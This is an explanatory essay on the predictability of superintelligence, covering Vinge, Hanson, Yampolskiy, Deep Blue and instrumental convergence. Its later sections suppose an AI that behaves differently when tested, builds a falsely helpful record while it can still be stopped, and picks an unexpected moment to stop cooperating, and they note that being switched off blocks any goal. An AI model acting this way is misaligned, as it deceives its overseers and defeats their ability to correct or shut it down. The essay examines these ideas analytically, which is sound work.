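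In his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He went further in a 1995 magazine interview, now in Elon University's collection of predictions, saying that things were "completely unknowable" beyond the arrival of smarter machines. Both phrases sound like the strong form of the claim.

But Vinge's 1993 essay also speculates about the world after the singularity. He expected progress to become much faster, and he described minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves and share thoughts far faster than speech allows. He suggested that thinking about such minds would give us our best guesses about that world, so he can't have thought it was completely unknowable.

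Robin Hanson pressed Vinge on this question in 1998. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998), he invited 34 people to comment on the idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied to them, and a two-week email discussion followed.

In his replies, Vinge reduced his claim to a mild form that he thought "still very credible". Superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. His intuition still favoured the strong form, but he admitted he had no decisive argument for it. He had also come to find a more level-headed view increasingly plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's, but the mind would have extraordinarily good intuition.

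So the weak form is the one Vinge was prepared to defend, and he repeated it at a conference, saying that what lay beyond the singularity was "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before" (Vinge, 2005). He also kept speculating, and in the 1998 discussion he ranked several futures by likelihood, with a very hard takeoff first and no singularity second. He wrote that in a soft takeoff, speculating about superhuman minds would be a matter of life and death.

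Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", but questioned his timing. Most thoughtful people, he wrote, would agree that our descendants might become very hard to imagine over a billion years. Vinge expected this within a few years of the first superhuman AI, and Hanson saw no analysis to support that. For instance, he asked why, if faster thinking was supposed to bring faster progress, progress had sped up so much over the past hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed.

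After Vinge retreated to the weak form, Hanson complained by the end of the discussion that "singularity" now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds. That is easy to believe, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to prepare for a hard takeoff, which Vinge later said might take less than 100 hours, or a takeoff that lasts a century.

### Three schools

Writers often combine the event-horizon thesis with other ideas about the singularity that don't fit with it. Yudkowsky (2007) separated three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a strong claim:

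| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the future will bring more of it than people expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future far stranger than most science fiction | The future after such minds exist is absolutely unpredictable |
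| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can make themselves smarter still | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, and the process runs away to superintelligence |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly conflict. Suppose someone extends the historical growth in computing power to 2099, and AI passes human level well before then. The strong event-horizon claim implies that the later part of this curve is worthless, because it depends on the decisions of minds we can't predict. The strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that the curve rises much too slowly. These two claims also conflict with each other, because predicting a runaway process means predicting what smarter minds will do.

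The event-horizon school's core and strong claims are hard to reconcile. The core claim, that the future will be far stranger than science fiction, is a forecast. If the strong claim were true, nobody would have any reason to expect a strange future rather than a dull one.

All the growth models of self-improving AI continue past the point where AI becomes better than people at research, so the strong form would rule them all out. The weak form only adds a reason to be cautious about these models, whose results already depend heavily on a few poorly measured numbers.

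### Altman's event horizon

The phrase reached a much wider audience in June 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive used it to mean something else. *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025) begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The rest of the essay is full of predictions, which would make little sense if Altman had meant Vinge's event horizon. He expected systems that could come up with new insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. He thought people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes.

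Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which fits Altman's essay better. Altman wrote that existing tools were already helping researchers build better AI, and called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". He described progress as one smooth curve and most of the path ahead as "now lit", which is nearly the opposite of an opaque wall.

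Altman's use of "event horizon" matches a different feature of a black hole. A traveller could cross the horizon of a very large one without noticing, but could never come back. On this reading, Altman was claiming that the takeoff had begun and would continue, whether or not anyone could see where it led. He came closest to Vinge's weak form when he wrote that it was hard even to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035.

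His forecast for 2026 has come true, since AI has proved several famous conjectures this year. That is some reason to trust his judgement about near-term AI, but it doesn't count against the event-horizon thesis, which is about minds smarter than any that exist now.

### What Deep Blue's programmers knew

The usual argument for the strong form uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. If you could predict every one of Deep Blue's moves, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. You can't play that well, so you can't predict all its moves. A superintelligence would be like Deep Blue in every field, so its future would be completely unpredictable.

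Deep Blue's programmers couldn't foresee its chess moves, but they knew it would try to win, and they had good reason to expect it to beat almost everyone. Arbital uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for this state of mind, in which we become more sure of how things will turn out but less sure what an agent will do as it gets smarter than us.

Chess ratings let us put numbers on this. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent can expect an average score per game of:

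**expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))**

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 60 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Suppose one chess player is rated 800 points above the other, and you can correctly guess nine out of ten of the stronger player's moves. If the game lasts 40 moves and your guesses are independent, you'll get all of them right only about once in 68 games. But you can name the likely winner before the first move from the two ratings alone.

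The outcome of a contest is predictable only when the gap in ability is large. The lecture slides *Chess and Informatics* report that Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5. That is an average score of 0.58 per game, about what a 60-point rating advantage would produce. When an opponent is only slightly smarter, its moves are hard to predict and the result is uncertain as well.

The ratings also assume that both players start with equal pieces, which is why the comparison between Sable and a chess program was shaky. The formula gives the likely result but not the number of moves. A player with an 800-point advantage might win in 20 moves or in 70.

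Arbital uses a thought experiment to show that a smarter mind's unpredictability is different from randomness. Before each of Deep Blue's chess moves, you write down how likely you think each legal move is. A second machine, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random with those probabilities. You would assign the same probabilities to either machine's next move, but you should expect Deep Blue to play far better over a whole game.

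If RandomBlue makes a move you thought very unlikely, the move is probably just bad, and your chances of winning have improved. If Deep Blue makes it, you have probably missed something, and you are in more trouble than you thought. For the same reason, baffling behaviour from a superintelligence wouldn't be good evidence that it had made a mistake.

### How far does Yampolskiy's proof reach?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy turned the Deep Blue argument into a short proof by contradiction. As Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, sets it out:

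1. Suppose a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person can then make the same decisions, and so is as smart as the superintelligence.
3. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person.
4. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

Yampolskiy defines a system as unpredictable if nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict which specific actions it will take, even knowing its final goals. He states that forecasts can still do better than chance. The subtitle of the published version of *Unpredictability of AI* makes the limit of his claim clearer by referring to predicting "All Actions" of a smarter agent.

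The proof shows only that people can't predict all of a superintelligence's decisions. It would hold even if they could predict 999 out of every thousand. The one they missed might be the decision that mattered, but the proof doesn't show that it would be. Some decisions are easy to predict. A chess player in check with only one legal move will make that move, and a beginner can predict it as well as a grandmaster can. Arbital makes a similar exception for small, closed problems where people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses.

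The second step also assumes that predicting a decision takes the same ability as making it. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* raises the objection that someone could in principle work through all of Deep Blue's calculations on paper. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, a person would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its calculations and over 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes, so the prediction would be correct but too late to be useful. Yampolskiy's conclusion therefore seems right as a claim about what people can predict in time with their own abilities.

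People might also predict what an AI will do by putting a copy of it in the same situation and watching, without needing to understand its reasoning. This works well for a chess program but less well for an AI that acts in the world, because nobody can give the copy a situation that hasn't happened yet, and an AI that suspects it is being tested may behave differently.

A system can be hard to predict without being smart. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an AI less capable than a person overall could still surprise us by looking for solutions where people seldom look.

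Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but never completely safe. His proof doesn't quite establish that complete safety is impossible, because people can sometimes limit what a system does without predicting its choices. Nobody knows which move a chess program will make next, but if it can only send moves to a board, it can't empty a bank account. A superintelligence connected to the world would have far more options, some of which its owners wouldn't recognise as dangerous. That is a good reason to doubt any promise of complete safety, but it depends on how many options the AI has, which the proof doesn't address.

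He also cites Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that rules out any general method for telling whether every possible program has a given kind of behaviour. People can still prove things about one particular program, as engineers do for some safety-critical software. It is much harder to say whether anyone could do the same for a superintelligence.

### Goldfish, butterflies and people

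Vinge liked to compare people facing superhuman minds to goldfish or other animals facing people. If the comparison is right, we would have little hope of understanding even roughly what was going on.

Hanson objected that not every creature is baffled by more intelligent ones. A goldfish fails to understand us mainly because it can't think abstractly about anything. People can, and they have built sciences of language, computation and the mind. Vinge summarised the point as saying that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. He had no conclusive answer.

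Understanding slowly could be a serious handicap, though. If a superintelligence could teach us its plan in a year, we could understand the plan in principle, but it would still be a complete surprise to a government that had only a week. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against the claim that we could never understand than against the claim that we wouldn't understand in time.

He also complained, on more practical grounds, that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that kept many clever people from thinking past a certain point. He asked Vinge to rebuke fans who told others not to try.

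Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the email discussion, accepted the animal comparison but drew a different lesson from it. Finney (1998) wrote that insects don't understand people, but their instincts contain a simple model of a world that includes people. A butterfly avoids large animals, and some people do try to catch butterflies, so its model is accurate within its limits. Lice and cockroaches have done very well by living alongside us. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without coming close to understanding them.

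This is a good answer to the strong form, since even a butterfly can predict some of what people do, but it is less reassuring about survival. A butterfly's instinctive model of humans helps it dodge a hand but leaves out ploughing and insecticide, which harm butterflies far more than collectors do. Insects also acquired their instincts over a vast number of generations and deaths, whereas people would have to get their model of a superintelligence right within the first generation.

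Nick Bostrom, then a young philosopher, thought it was a mistake to make unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity. He argued that if people had no idea how their actions would affect the world afterwards, they would have no reason to try to make it go well. He also made predictions, several of which Yampolskiy quotes. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought people could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. And because people would build the first superintelligence, they could influence its values, which would then determine what the world became.

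The last prediction now looks the weakest. In 1998, Bostrom thought a superintelligence would have its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake, so one could foresee the distant future by asking what a few influential people wanted. By the time he wrote *Superintelligence*, he treated that mistake as the main danger. His 1998 method fails if developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend.

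### What would still be predictable

A known goal is the best starting point for prediction. We already use goals to predict what companies will do, even though companies can do things no individual can. Damien Sullivan, a participant in the 1998 discussion, mentioned the common remark that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Yet anyone can predict that Boeing will try to sell aeroplanes at a profit. Similarly, if we knew that a superintelligence wanted to cure a certain disease, we could expect the disease to become rarer, though we might not guess whether the cure would be a drug, a vaccine or something nobody had thought of.

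The date would be much harder to guess, because it would depend on which cure the AI chose, and we can't predict that. A drug might need a year of trials, whereas a change in diet could start tomorrow. People could use the length of a trial to estimate the wait only if they already knew the cure would be a drug.

Some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. An AI whose goal is to prove theorems needs chips and electricity, and so does one whose goal is to make money or win a war. None of them can achieve its goal once it is switched off. Researchers call this "instrumental convergence". Arbital argues that, because of it, people could recognise an alien machine as the work of intelligent designers even if they had no idea what it was for. They might see, for example, that superconducting cables were carrying power efficiently without knowing what the power was for.

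Yampolskiy calls these intermediate goals universal, which seems too strong. An AI whose only goal was to finish a small task and shut down would have little use for a power station. The prediction is reasonable for an AI with large, open-ended goals, but it doesn't establish how fast that AI would act. Sable and Agent-4 both need computing power, for example, but how soon they can use it depends on what they start with.

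Competition could make AIs' behaviour predictable even if we didn't know their goals. If many AIs had to pay for their own electricity, the ones that wasted it would tend to run out of money, and after a while most of the survivors would be efficient. Finney suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be the sort of simple conclusion we could still draw about smarter minds. This reasoning only works if there are competitors and enough time for the inefficient ones to disappear. If one project gained a decisive lead in the first few months, it could waste electricity without being driven out by a rival.

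### Limits on any intelligence

The physicist Michael Nielsen, another of the 1998 commentators, thought people could make progress by ruling things out. He argued that prediction doesn't require certainty, only a reason to think some futures more likely than others. People can also discover new limits before a superintelligence exists. In 1982, physicists proved that no device can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. They used equations known since the 1920s, so someone could have found the limit decades earlier.

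Genewein and colleagues list several limits that would bind any superintelligence, including the speed of light, the slowness of experiments and construction, and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information (Landauer's limit). No computer can answer certain questions, and others would take even a very fast computer far too long.

These limits are solid, but most are too far beyond current technology to determine what happens in the first year. At room temperature, a data centre drawing one gigawatt could erase about 3.5 × 10^29 bits every second before reaching Landauer's limit, far more than any existing one does. The limits on hard computing problems usually concern the worst cases, and a good approximate answer is often enough. A delivery company, for instance, can use a short route even if it isn't the shortest possible.

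Genewein and colleagues accept that it is hard to infer from the list which concrete abilities a superintelligence would have. For example, the list doesn't settle whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate of the eighteenth century.

Amodei's essay also includes a more everyday limit, chaos. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. After 12 bounces, an initial error the size of an atom grows as large as a disk. AI Impacts states the general lesson in the title of another post, *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*.

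Good pinball players watch the ball and use the flippers rather than calculating 12 bounces ahead. A superintelligence could deal with an unpredictable world in the same way, by acting, seeing what happened and correcting course. It might therefore achieve its goals even though chaos would prevent it from writing a perfect plan on the first day.

The most useful limits we can predict for a superintelligence come from subjects we understand well. Yampolskiy quotes the example of turning lead into gold. We know enough chemistry to be confident that no mind can do it with ordinary chemical reactions. Human psychology is complicated and has surprised us many times, so it is much safer to bet that a superintelligence won't make gold in a test tube than that it won't talk its way past a guard. A sceptic can question even the chemistry, by asking why our generation should be the first to have found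 the true laws of the universe. People in the tenth century couldn't have anticipated what people in the twentieth would be able to do, even though both had the same kind of brain.

### When nobody knows the goal

The concept of Vingean uncertainty is most useful when we know what the smarter agent wants, as we do in chess. We might not know what a superintelligence wants, and in that case making it more capable doesn't make the future much easier to predict.

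Suppose an AI might have any one of five goals, all equally likely as far as we know, and each would lead to a different world. If the AI achieves its goal 99% of the time, each of the five worlds has a probability of just under 20%. Making the AI more capable could raise that figure to at most 20%. Knowing how capable the AI is lets us predict that one of the five worlds will almost certainly happen, but doesn't help us predict which one.

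The obvious way to work out an AI's goal is to look at what it has already done. Arbital suggests that if a simple description fits what the AI's past actions have achieved, that description might be its goal, and we could expect it to keep pursuing the same thing. This works for Deep Blue, whose long record of trying to win at chess is hard to explain any other way.

Predicting what an AI will do from its past behavior works badly when the AI knows people are watching, since a patient hostile AI would build up the same helpful record as a friendly one while people could still stop it. Researchers might do better by studying how the AI works inside, as the staff of OpenBrain try to do in *AI 2027*.

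The hardest thing to predict about a hostile superintelligence is when it would stop cooperating. A chess player can often see that a stronger opponent is going to attack, but not on which move. The superintelligence would choose the moment itself, and it would have strong reason to pick one that people didn't expect.
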